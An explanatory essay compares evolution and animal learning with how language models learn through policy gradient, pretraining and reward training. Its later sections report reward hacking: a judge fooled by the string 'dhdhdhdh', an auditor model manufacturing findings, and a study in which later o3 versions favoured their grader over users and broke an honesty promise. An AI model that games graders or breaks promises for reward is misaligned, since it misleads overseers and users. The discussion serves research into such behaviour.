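Neural networks usually learn from reward by a different rule. The network produces a number called a *logit* for each action. A formula called *softmax* then turns the logits into probabilities, with each probability proportional to *e* raised to its logit. *Policy gradient* methods change the logits in the direction that most increases the average reward.

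Suppose there are two actions, with rewards 1 and 0, and the better one has probability *p*. The average reward is also *p*, so the replicator equation gives a rate of *p*(1 − *p*). Under policy gradient, the better action's logit rises at the rate *p*(1 − *p*) and the other's falls at the same rate, so the gap between them widens at 2*p*(1 − *p*). But a small widening of the gap raises the probability by only *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

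rate of change of *p* = 2*p*²(1 − *p*)².

| Probability of the better action | Replicator rate | Policy-gradient rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0162 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

These are average rates. A larger step size would raise any of them, but no single step size can make the two columns agree, because the ratio between them changes with the probability. The replicator rate is between five and six times the policy-gradient rate at a probability of 0.1, and about 50 times at 0.01. Going from 1% to 50% takes 4.6 units of time under the replicator equation and 54 under policy gradient. A rare but useful mutation spreads through a large population at a steady percentage rate, whereas policy gradient barely increases the probability of a rare but useful action.

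In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) show why this matters when circumstances change. In their example, a player has to match an opponent's choice of heads or tails, and a third option always loses. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By then, policy gradient has made tails very improbable, so it recovers slowly. A method based on the replicator equation adapts much faster. Hennes and colleagues get a similar improvement for neural networks by leaving out the extra factor of *p*, a one-line change to the algorithm.

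*Natural policy gradient* removes the mismatch in another way. An ordinary gradient treats a change of 1 in a logit as equally large everywhere, even though it hardly affects a probability close to zero. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities, so it allows larger changes to the logits where they have little effect. In the two-action example, the gap between the logits then widens at a constant rate of 1, the difference in reward, so the probability rises at *p*(1 − *p*), as in the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves this for any number of actions by showing that the correction cancels the effect of softmax, so each logit rises at the rate of its own reward. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) derives the replicator form for PPO too, but only for an idealised version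 with continuous time and exact knowledge of how good each action is.

These results assume that every action has its own logit, which can change without affecting the others. In a language model, however, the same weights influence the probabilities of all possible answers. Rewarding a polite answer to one question may therefore make the model more polite on other questions too, an effect that the replicator equation does not include.

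### One formula for selection and learning

The biologist Steven Frank (2025) proposes a more general link in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. He starts from the Price equation, which divides any change in a population's average trait value into a part due to changing frequencies and a part due to changes in the individuals themselves. The first part, the effect of selection, equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of relative fitness on the trait. Suppose beak length in a bird population has a variance of 4 square millimetres, and each extra millimetre raises relative fitness by 0.05. If offspring have the same beak lengths as their parents, the average beak length increases by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 millimetres in a generation.

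Frank generalises this to

change = metric × force + bias + noise.

In natural selection, the force is the slope of fitness and the metric is the variation in the population. In gradient descent, the force is the negative slope of the loss and the metric is the learning rate. Bias includes momentum, which many training methods use to keep the weights moving in the direction of earlier steps. An evolution strategy fits especially well because its update is proportional to the change that selection would produce in the average of the altered copies.

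As a population becomes more uniform, the slope of fitness across its members approaches the gradient at a single point, but the population's variance also approaches zero. If all the birds have identical beaks, selection can't change the average beak length, however useful a longer beak would be. Gradient descent uses the same formula with a learning rate chosen by a developer in place of the variance, so it still moves when there is no variation.

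Frank calls the law "simply a notational partition of change" and says it isn't an empirical hypothesis. It is useful for comparing algorithms and finding new ones. But it also covers Newton's method, which calculates each step from the slope and curvature at one point, so a process can fit the law without selecting anything.

### Is all machine learning variation and selection?

Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, argue that most machine learning is a form of the process Campbell described. Their version starts with a problem, proposes one or more solutions by any method, measures how good they are, keeps the better ones over time and repeats. Gradient descent fits this definition because it measures the loss, uses the slope to move to a hopefully better set of weights, and measures again.

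They find two such processes in deep learning, one inside the other. In the outer one, developers try different settings, such as the learning rate, train a network with each and keep the best. This is clearly generate-and-test. The inner one, gradient descent, is much less like it. Each step produces only one new set of weights, and ordinary training adopts it without checking whether it is better than the last. Training continues from there even if the step was too large and the loss went up. The improvement comes from the slope of the loss, which the method calculates before changing the weights.

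A better argument for selection inside gradient descent starts from a network's random initial weights. Nielson and Elton cite experiments in which researchers found smaller networks that perform well inside large random ones by removing connections and leaving the remaining weights unchanged. This is selection among existing parts, much as the immune system selects among existing cells. But the researchers used gradients to decide which connections to keep, and ordinary training also changes the weights.

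Nielson and Elton admit some exceptions. A naive Bayes classifier, such as a simple spam filter, counts how often each word appears in spam and in other mail, then combines the counts with a fixed formula. A formula can also find the best straight line through data at once, while gradient descent approaches the same line in steps. Nielson and Elton conclude that Campbell may have been wrong to think that variation and selection are the only source of knowledge.

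Their definition has the same weakness as the strong claim about animal learning. Gradient descent fits it only if variants no longer have to be blind and a calculated correction counts as a proposal. By that definition, a thermostat that turns up the heating in proportion to the cold would also be proposing solutions and keeping the better ones.

### What carries over to gradient descent

Gradient descent and natural selection both improve what exists through small changes, so both can get stuck. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina. Rerouting them would probably take many changes that would be useless or harmful on their own. A network can likewise reach a point where no small change to its weights lowers the loss, even though a very different set of weights would do better.

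Gradient descent and selection also both improve only what the test measures. If every wolf in a set of training photographs stands in snow, a network can lower its loss by learning to detect snow. Neither process can correct this kind of error until the test changes.

Natural selection acts on a population, whereas ordinary training updates a single set of weights. A population can hold many variants at once, including rare ones that become useful when conditions change. Developers can add a population to training, as in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), which trained 8 or 16 models side by side, replaced some along the way and mutated their training settings. The best of the 16 solved 81.0% of the test puzzles, against 79.4% for the best of the 8.

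Gradient descent also lacks recombination. Sexual reproduction can bring together useful mutations that arose in different ancestors, but a single network has no second line of descent to combine with. An evolution strategy blends the changes in all its copies, which differs from inheriting some genes from one parent and some from the other.

The most important difference is that mutation is blind. A mutation arises without regard to whether it will help, while a gradient step uses information about which direction lowers the loss. That information covers only the examples in use and a short distance around the current weights, so it doesn't predict where a long series of steps will lead.

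Fine-tuning by reward can combine selection with calculation. Training compares several answers by their reward, and backpropagation then calculates how to change each weight to make the better ones more likely, without trying out other weights.

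## Which layer does pretraining resemble?

Fine-tuning by reward needs a network that sometimes gives good answers. A network with random weights writes gibberish, so there is hardly anything to reward. Andrej Karpathy met this problem in OpenAI's early years, while working on a program meant to learn to operate web pages by trial and reward. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and rewards came too rarely for it to learn. Programs that use computers today start from a pretrained language model instead.

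In the October 2025 podcast episode *AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that he calls pretraining "crappy evolution". A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes because evolution has already built most of what running takes. Nobody knows how to repeat evolution on a computer, but training a network to imitate internet text also gives it a lot of ability before reward learning begins. Karpathy is comparing what the two processes provide, and he warns that they work very differently. He calls language models "ghosts" rather than animals.

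In February 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that pretraining lies somewhere between human evolution and what a person learns during life.

A third answer is that pretraining resembles the learning of Godfrey-Smith's Humean creature, though he doesn't make this comparison himself. Like such a creature, a model trained to predict the next word learns what follows what, without acting or earning a reward. The three answers conflict less than they seem to, because Karpathy's is about what pretraining is for, Amodei's is mostly about where it starts and how much data it needs, and the Humean one is about how the model learns.

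### Knowledge or a way of learning

Patel objected to Karpathy's comparison of pretraining to evolution. He argued that evolution gives an animal an algorithm for finding knowledge rather than knowledge itself, whereas pretraining fills the weights with facts. A model's weights are like a finished brain that developers can copy whole, but an animal's brain has to grow from DNA, which has far too little room to list the brain's connections.

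Karpathy partly agreed, but replied that during pretraining the network both picks up facts and develops general procedures, including the ones behind in-context learning. He would like to keep the procedures, which he calls the "cognitive core", and remove many of the facts. He suspects that models rely on that knowledge too much and do worse on problems unlike anything on the internet.

Recent experiments suggest that training on artificial data can teach a network how to learn from human text it has never seen. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a network trained only on sequences from artificial languages, each with its own randomly chosen rules. No language appeared twice, so the network could do well only by working out the rules from each sequence. Although it had never seen human text, it learned to predict such text from examples in its input. The forum post *Dissolving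 the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a similar result by Lee and colleagues (2026). They first trained a network on cellular automata, grids whose cells change by simple local rules. The network then learned from ordinary text, mathematics or code about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. A first stage with ten times as much web text helped less.

Whether pretraining supplies facts or a way of learning therefore depends heavily on the training data. Patel's description of evolution is also too simple, because animals inherit something very like knowledge. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) gives the example of deer mice, whose species dig differently shaped burrows. Young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own species. Evolution and pretraining both supply some knowledge and some way of learning,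 and Patel's better argument is about how much information can fit.

### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which is two bits of information, so the genome can hold at most

3,000,000,000 × 2 / 8 = 750,000,000 bytes,

or 0.75 gigabytes. Patel spoke of three gigabytes, and Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), repeats the figure. It would be right for a text file that spends a whole byte on each letter of DNA. The correction helps his objection, since it leaves evolution a quarter of the room he allowed it. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times as much.

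The gap between a genome and a brain is far wider. Zador assumes a brain with 10¹¹ nerve cells and 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is slightly more than 10¹¹. Listing every target would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if all of it described the brain.

This argument applies only to large brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells and so only about 91,000 possible connections. Its genome can hold around 200 million bits, easily enough to specify which connections exist, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. In such an animal, evolution could provide a nearly finished network, much as pretraining does.

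### Storage and learned information

Patel also divided the model's storage by the amount of text it had read. A model of this size, Llama 3, trained on about 15 trillion pieces of text, which gives

70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion = about 0.07 bits per piece.

He compared this with the temporary results that the model stores for each piece of its current input, about 320 kilobytes, and found a 35-million-fold difference. He suggested this might be why models seem so much more intelligent when they work with material in their current input.

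Both numbers measure storage space, which is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. The weights take up 140 gigabytes even before training, when they are random and contain no information about any text. The model also can't learn 320 kilobytes from one token, because a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. The rest of the 320 kilobytes is computed from the weights and the earlier input.

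In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much weights can retain by training small models on random sequences. These sequences have no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The models memorised more as the dataset grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra space went unused.

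If that rate held for 70 billion weights, the model could retain about 32 gigabytes, or 0.017 bits per piece of training text. But the rate varies with the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts earlier estimates at 2 to 4 bits per weight, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 for networks that memorised random labels.

Even a perfect measure of memorised bits would miss the general patterns a model learns, which matter a great deal. Morris and colleagues separate memorising a particular text from learning the pattern behind it, and point out that a model can answer a sum it has never seen. The rule for addition takes little space and covers endlessly many sums. Similarly, the genome's 0.75 gigabytes limit how many separate facts evolution can pass on, but a short rule can have a large effect on a growing brain.

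### The genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the squeeze between generations the *genomic bottleneck*. Since the genome can't list the connections of a large brain, it has to contain rules for making them. "Connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size. Zador thinks the shortage of space may even help, because short rules can't capture the accidents of one ancestor's life and are more likely to work in new situations. (He adds that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so ours could have been larger. But a larger genome isn't necessarily a more informative one, since much of it can be repeated sequence.)

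Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, built a model of this. Every cell in a network gets a label, a short string of zeros and ones. A second, much smaller network acts as the genome. It takes the labels of two cells and calculates the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to approximate the resulting connections, and then used the small one to generate a new large network. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times.

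A genome of 1,973 numbers produced a network of 636,010 numbers for recognising handwritten digits. This network got 94% of the digits right before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. A genome of 613 numbers gave 79%. On small colour photographs of objects such as cats and aeroplanes, a genome 92 times smaller than its network gave 76% before training, compared with 89% after full training.

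These networks started at a higher level but did not learn any faster. On the photographs, once randomly initialised networks reached the same score, the two learning curves matched from there. The bottleneck passed on an ability to do the task but left the ability to learn unchanged, which is almost the reverse of Patel's account. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) is closer to his account because it passes rules for changing connections through the bottleneck instead of the connections themselves.

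Evidence that the bottleneck favours general solutions is mixed. Starting from the digit genome slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothes. When a network trained on photographs had to learn house numbers, the compressed version transferred as well as the full one, and better for the earliest layers. In a test with simulated cheetahs learning to run, ordinary training often produced animals that tumbled or slid on their backs, while those from the compressed genome ran normally and adapted faster when the experimenters raised gravity by half. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also reports that connections made through a bottleneck keep a simpler structure than directly learned ones.

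Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent throughout, and they admit that copying learned connections back into the genome resembles Lamarck's theory more than Darwin's. Their experiments therefore show what a small genome could contain, but not that natural selection would find it.

Ordinary pretraining has no such bottleneck. Fine-tuning starts from all the weights, including whatever they store about particular web pages. Zador draws the same contrast with *transfer learning*, in which a network trained on one task becomes the starting point for another. The lack of a bottleneck weakens the comparison with evolution. It also suggests why Karpathy has to wish for a cognitive core, while evolution's bottleneck made something similar hard to avoid.

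### Between evolution and childhood

Amodei suggests that pretraining, and reward training too, does part of what evolution does for humans and part of what growing up does. His reasons are that a language model starts as random numbers, while a baby's brain already has regions connected to particular senses and muscles, and that models read trillions of words, which no person could. He orders human adaptation from evolution to long-term learning, short-term learning and immediate reaction, and thinks the stages of a language model fall between these points. Zador had made a similar argument in 2019. Training a network means finding regularities that animals get partly from their genes and partly from experience, so he thought "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning".

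Language models train on far more text than a person encounters. In the June essay, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million by adulthood. A model trained on fifteen trillion pieces of text gets 75,000 times as many, and newer models train on more.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that much of this comparison is unfair, because it sets a person with a lot of prior knowledge against a network with none. In an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), people normally finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but they took over 20 minutes when the objects were disguised so that they couldn't tell a ladder from a wall or a key from a monster. Prior knowledge clearly matters, but the players were adults, so the experiment doesn't show how much of that knowledge they inherited and how much they learned in childhood.

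The post also concedes that saying "evolution" only moves the question elsewhere. Something in those three billion base pairs has to make a child learn quickly, and it can't be a copy of what models learn from trillions of words. Patel adds that evolution can't explain why models still need so much data after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. (The post answers that a pretrained model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its input, so this depends on which kind of learning one counts.)

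Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubts that pretraining has any human counterpart. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that pretraining is meant to stand in for both evolution and early life, but that people know much less than models and know it more deeply. He also described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still talk well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever takes this as a hint that evolution builds in a sense of what is worth doing, which may or may not be learnable from text. In the terms used for animals, evolution supplies reinforcers as well as abilities, and next-word prediction doesn't obviously supply any reinforcers.

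"Between" therefore reasonably describes what pretraining has to do, but we can infer little from it about how pretraining works, because a process can replace part of evolution without working like evolution.

### Learning what follows what

Suppose a model has read "salt and" and considers only three continuations, to which it gives these probabilities: "pepper" 0.5, "vinegar" 0.2 and "sugar" 0.3. The text continues with "vinegar". With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct piece, gradient descent pushes each continuation's logit by an amount proportional to

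(1 if it came next, otherwise 0) − predicted probability.

The pushes are −0.5 for "pepper", +0.8 for "vinegar" and −0.3 for "sugar". The text provides a correction for all three words, although the model never tried any of them.

If "pepper" follows 60% of the time across the training text, "vinegar" 30% and "sugar" 10%, the average pushes are +0.1, +0.1 and −0.2. They reach zero only when the model's probabilities match these frequencies. For a Skinnerian learner rewarded for each correct guess, the best policy would instead be to say "pepper" every time, which would be right 60% of the time. Guessing in proportion to the frequencies would be right only 46% of the time.

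Calling a lower loss a reward blurs a useful distinction. A reward measures how well the learner's chosen action turned out, and the learner must discover whether another would have been better. In pretraining, the text supplies the actual next token, which is the same whatever the model predicts. Similarly, Pavlov's dog gets food after the bell whether or not it salivates.

Unlike conditioning, which attaches a new signal to an old response, pretraining starts with a random network that has no useful responses. It also produces much more than pairs of associated words. Amodei recalls giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, which it continued by roughly fitting a line. And because people write about what they did and what happened as a result, a model can learn about the consequences of actions from text. "Humean" therefore describes only the signal a model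 learns from, not how complicated the result can be.

The same four questions can be put to each process:

| Process | What varies | What the signal is | What is stored | What passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes across a population | Survival and offspring | DNA | DNA |
| Classical conditioning | No rival variants needed, since one brain changes | Which events come together | Strengths of connections | Nothing through the genes |
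| Pretraining | No rival variants needed, since one set of weights changes | The next piece of text | Weights | All the weights, to fine-tuning |
| Developers' choices | Architectures, data mixtures, training runs | Test results, costs, users' reactions | Code, data and records | Designs, and sometimes weights |

In the first two columns of answers, pretraining matches conditioning almost exactly. It differs most in what is passed on. Pope stresses in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that what animals learn during life is lost when their generation dies. Developers keep a model's weights and can start any number of later models from them. Pretraining therefore resembles a Humean animal's learning, except that later models can inherit the result, in far more detail than a genome carries.

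### Selection among designs

The choices developers make before pretraining are a closer counterpart to natural selection than pretraining itself. Patel's June essay suggests that evolution found something like good training settings and loss functions, while each brain still has to learn the equivalent of its weights. In machine learning, developers choose the settings and loss functions, along with the architecture, which is the plan of what connects to what. Zador's example is the convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detector all over an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately that a cat on the left is still a cat on the right.

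Developers select data in the same way. Amodei recalls that models up to and including GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, trained on narrow collections such as literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of web pages and generalised much better, and later developers kept the broad approach. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls DNA "nature's pre-trained large models", but also compares early evolution to the way language models develop today. The second comparison is better if it refers to successive models, since developers copy and alter designs that do well while others disappear.

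This process is much less blind than mutation, because developers read one another's results and have reasons for what they try. It also tests far fewer candidates, because a full pretraining run is too expensive to repeat for every idea, while evolution could draw on the lives of quadrillions of animals. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) tries to automate part of the search by looking for programs that generate useful early training data, but the direct way to test each program would be to train a new network from scratch.

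Selection continues after models are finished. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy describes "commercial evolution", in which companies show different versions to many users and keep those that bring people back. He thinks this favours models that flatter. Sutskever suspects that published tests have a similar influence, because developers who want good scores at release choose what to train next with those tests in mind.

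## Which layer does fine-tuning resemble?

A pretrained model given a question may answer it, or may add more questions as if continuing an exam paper. Fine-tuning makes it answer, by imitation or by reward. Only fine-tuning by reward involves trying out responses, so it is the obvious candidate for Dennett's Skinnerian layer.

### Learning from examples

Fine-tuning by imitation uses the same Humean signal as pretraining, which is what follows what. But developers use it for something closer to social learning, because the model learns a way of behaving from people who already behave that way.

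Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, treats OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as the standard case. OpenAI first fine-tuned a model on answers people had written, then trained a second model on people's comparisons between answers and used its scores to reward the first. Karpathy told Patel that the first step astonished him because a little training on text laid out as conversation turned a program that completed documents into an assistant that kept its knowledge from pretraining. The examples were far too few to teach it everything it could now explain, so they must mostly have changed how it used what it had already learned.

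A language model that only imitates will copy wrong answers as readily as right ones. The "critical learners" in the models of culture avoided this problem by copying first and turning to trial and error if the copied behaviour failed. Developers now use a similar order. Lambert describes training models on worked examples of reasoning before heavy reward training. This order isn't compulsory, though. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reward straight after pretraining, then used it to seed the reasoning of its finished model, R1, released in January 2025.

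Some developers now combine the two signals. They train several specialist models by reward, then have a single new model write its own answers and use the specialists' predictions to correct it word by word.

### One round of reward training

Suppose the problem is to find how many zeros are at the end of 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 100. The training software gives the model this problem eight times. The answers differ because the software picks each word at random, according to the model's probabilities. In two answers, the model counts how often 5 divides the product and correctly gets 24. In the other six, it counts the zeros in 10, 20, …, 100 and gets 11.

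An automatic check gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the group's mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus this mean.

| Answers | Reward | Group mean | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | 0.25 | +0.75 |
| 6 wrong | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The eight advantages add up to zero. (GRPO, the method mentioned earlier, usually also divides them by the group's standard deviation, 0.433, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58.)

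The software then goes through every answer piece by piece. It pushes each logit by

advantage × ((1 if the model wrote this piece, otherwise 0) − predicted probability).

Suppose the model chose its method with a single word, with a probability of 0.25 for "fives" and 0.75 for "zeros". Each correct answer pushes the logit for "fives" up by 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Each wrong answer also pushes it up, by 0.0625, because making "zeros" less likely makes "fives" more likely. The average push over the eight answers is about 0.19, and the logit for "zeros" is pushed down by the same amount. If the logits moved by exactly these amounts, the chance of counting fives would rise from 25% to about 33%. In practice, backpropagation works out small changes to the weights that move the logits in roughly these directions.

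Fine-tuning by imitation uses the same formula as reward training, but with text someone else wrote and the advantage fixed at 1. Reward training can also make words less likely, but it provides no learning signal when every answer in a group earns the same reward. If the model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of its groups of eight answers will contain no success and therefore provide no signal.

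Even a successful group provides little information, because each entire answer gets only one score. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". If an answer takes two wrong turns before reaching 24, training makes the wrong turns more likely too. Skinner saw something similar in pigeons that he fed at fixed intervals regardless of what they did. Many began to repeat whatever they happened to be doing when the food came.

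Comparing many answers reduces the problem. Suppose a useless detour appears in one of the two correct answers and three of the six wrong ones. The advantages of those four answers add up to 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, so the detour is not reinforced overall. A useful step that appears in both correct answers and one wrong one gets a total of 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. Scoring each step separately would be more direct, but Karpathy says it is hard to automate because it isn't obvious how much credit a partial solution deserves.

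### How good is the match with Skinnerian learning?

The procedure has what a Skinnerian creature needs: varied actions, a result for each, and a lasting change in later behavior. The advantage also resembles the prediction error in animal learning, with the group mean as the expected reward. An animal can't repeat exactly the same situation several times to get such a mean, so its expectation has to come from earlier experience.

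The attempts are much less blind than the word "trial" suggests. This model got the problem right a quarter of the time before it received any reward. Pretraining had already ruled out nearly every possible string of words, although the model still favoured the wrong method by three to one. Animals don't start from nothing either. A hungry rat inherits a tendency to sniff and paw at things, which makes it likely to press a lever eventually.

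Rewarding one answer also changes others, because all the model's answers depend on the same weights. The model may do better with 1 × 2 × … × 200, but it may also start counting factors in problems where that doesn't help. This would not have surprised Skinner, since pigeons that have learned to peck at a green light will also peck at a bluish one. But it conflicts with the simplest account of reward learning, in which each action has its own strength.

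A clearer mismatch is the location of the reinforcers. An animal inherits them and carries them in its body for life, whereas a language model's rewards come from the training software, and nothing in the network has to function as pleasure or pain. Once training stops, the results of the model's actions no longer change its weights.

When answers are hard to check automatically, developers often use another model as a judge. The judge is a vicarious selector in Campbell's sense, since it stands in for a slower test by people. Training can move in the right direction even if the judge makes mistakes, though more slowly than with a perfect judge. For example, if the judge gives a reward of 1 to 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a correct answer still receives 0.7 more on average.

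But this calculation assumes that the judge accepts all kinds of wrong answers equally often, whereas training steers the model toward the kinds it accepts most. Karpathy describes a model that suddenly got perfect scores in mathematics. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judge happened to give full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but the new judge will have other weaknesses. Saccharin similarly fools an animal's sense of sweetness, although an animal can't try millions of substances to find one that does.

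The form of a test can make it harder to game. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a small model for investigating other models, in some of which they had planted a hidden behaviour. When a judge scored each investigation separately, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target was harder to fool. The researchers also had to include targets with no hidden behaviour, because without them the model raised too many false alarms.

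### Does reward training create abilities?

In the worked example, the model already used one method a quarter of the time, and reward made that method more common. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reward training only makes existing methods more common. They measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers to a problem is correct, for models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained models did better with one answer per problem, but the original models overtook them when the number of answers was large.

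A made-up example shows how this can happen when training makes a model more reliable but narrower. Suppose the original model solves an easy problem 40% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, and that training changes these figures to 95% and 0%. With one attempt at each, the trained model solves 0.95 problems on average and the original 0.42. With 200 attempts at each, the original almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the easy one.

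Yue and colleagues also found that the original models could already produce the reasoning that the reward-trained models used. Training on a stronger model's answers, however, could add new patterns of reasoning. On this view, a model can learn new reasoning by imitation but not by reward, which is the opposite of what one might expect from comparing imitation and reward learning in animals.

Lucky guesses make pass@k harder to interpret. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 tries. Lucky guesses can't easily explain programming results, though, because code has to pass tests.

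Other work also suggests that reward training makes fairly simple adjustments. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight models and seven training methods. Keeping only the most important direction of change in each table of weights preserved over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. The change also followed such a straight path that the early part of training predicted the result. These findings fit amplification well but don't prove it, because a simple change to a large network can have complicated effects.

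*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers the best reply to Yue and colleagues. It argues that reward can take a model beyond its original abilities if training moves from easier problems to harder ones. To see why the order could matter, suppose again that a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, so that fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a success. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate to one in 20, about a third of the groups will contain one, and training on the hard problem can begin. Similarly, the New Caledonian crows learned to drop the block only when the experimenters rewarded small steps towards doing so.

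*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) takes a position in between. It attributes the success of imitation followed by reward to new combinations of reusable skills and ways of passing information between them. Whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. Natural selection also acts on variants it didn't create, and it is still credited with producing the eye rather than merely amplifying it.

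Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) may offer a way to tell whether reward has amplified existing reasoning or led the model to a new method. Reward-trained models sometimes write their reasoning in strange, seemingly nonsensical language. In Koller's experiments, this happened specifically when the task required something nobody could elicit from the original model. If reward only amplifies existing reasoning, that reasoning should stay in the language the model learned from people. A model that has to find a new method has less reason to keep to that language, because only the result is checked. Koller also proves that fine-tuning by imitation cannot produce unlimited drift of this kind.

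The 2025 result may also be out of date. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek used about 5% as much processor time for R1's reward training as for its pretraining. For Beam, a model from October 2026, the figure was over 170%. Reward training's share of the actual calculations is smaller, because much of its processor time goes to generating answers. Lambert also doubts whether any "true base model" still exists, since developers now mix worked reasoning into the later stages of pretraining. Comparing a model before and after reward training may therefore miss abilities it had already learned in pretraining from text written by earlier reward-trained models.

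Reward training can probably do both, depending on how long it lasts, whether the problems get harder in manageable steps, and which strategies the model tries at the start. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which common strategies get more practice and so more reinforcement. This is consistent with the comparison with Skinner, who also had to wait for a pigeon to do something roughly right before he could reward it.

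### An act, a strategy or the pursuit of reward?

Rewarding the two correct answers could have taught the model to write "24" when it sees this problem, to count fives, or to work out what the checker will accept and write that. The reward is the same in each case, so we can't tell from it which one the model learned.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses "cognitive pattern" to mean any computation inside an AI that influences its actions. Training can give such a pattern more or less influence. A pattern can outlast the action it produces, so it may be the answer to the earlier question of what persists when reward makes an action more common. But a network's computations aren't neatly divided into patterns that can be counted.

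Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes *reward-hacking* from *reward-seeking*, which people often confuse. Reward-hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. In a well-known case, a program learned to spin a boat in circles during a racing game because this scored points, although it had no concept of reward. Reward-seeking means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on that. A reward-seeking model may behave well, for example by deciding against faking a test result because the grader would probably notice.

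*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed its grader wanted. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another; in the other copy's, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared the results. If each copy wrote in the style its grader supposedly preferred, it was putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

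This is much like the devaluation test for rats, since a model that has only acquired habits should ignore news about its grader. (The analogy isn't exact, because the documents changed which action would earn the reward, not how much the reward was worth.)

The documents had to give the grader and another party opposing preferences, because a model may infer one party's preferences from another's. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured a certain style. It concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law and adopted that style. When the documents described opposing preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

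The study mainly tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from several points in a long run of reward training that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. The model's choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. In another task, the model could complete the job only by breaking an explicit promise it had made to be honest.

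| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

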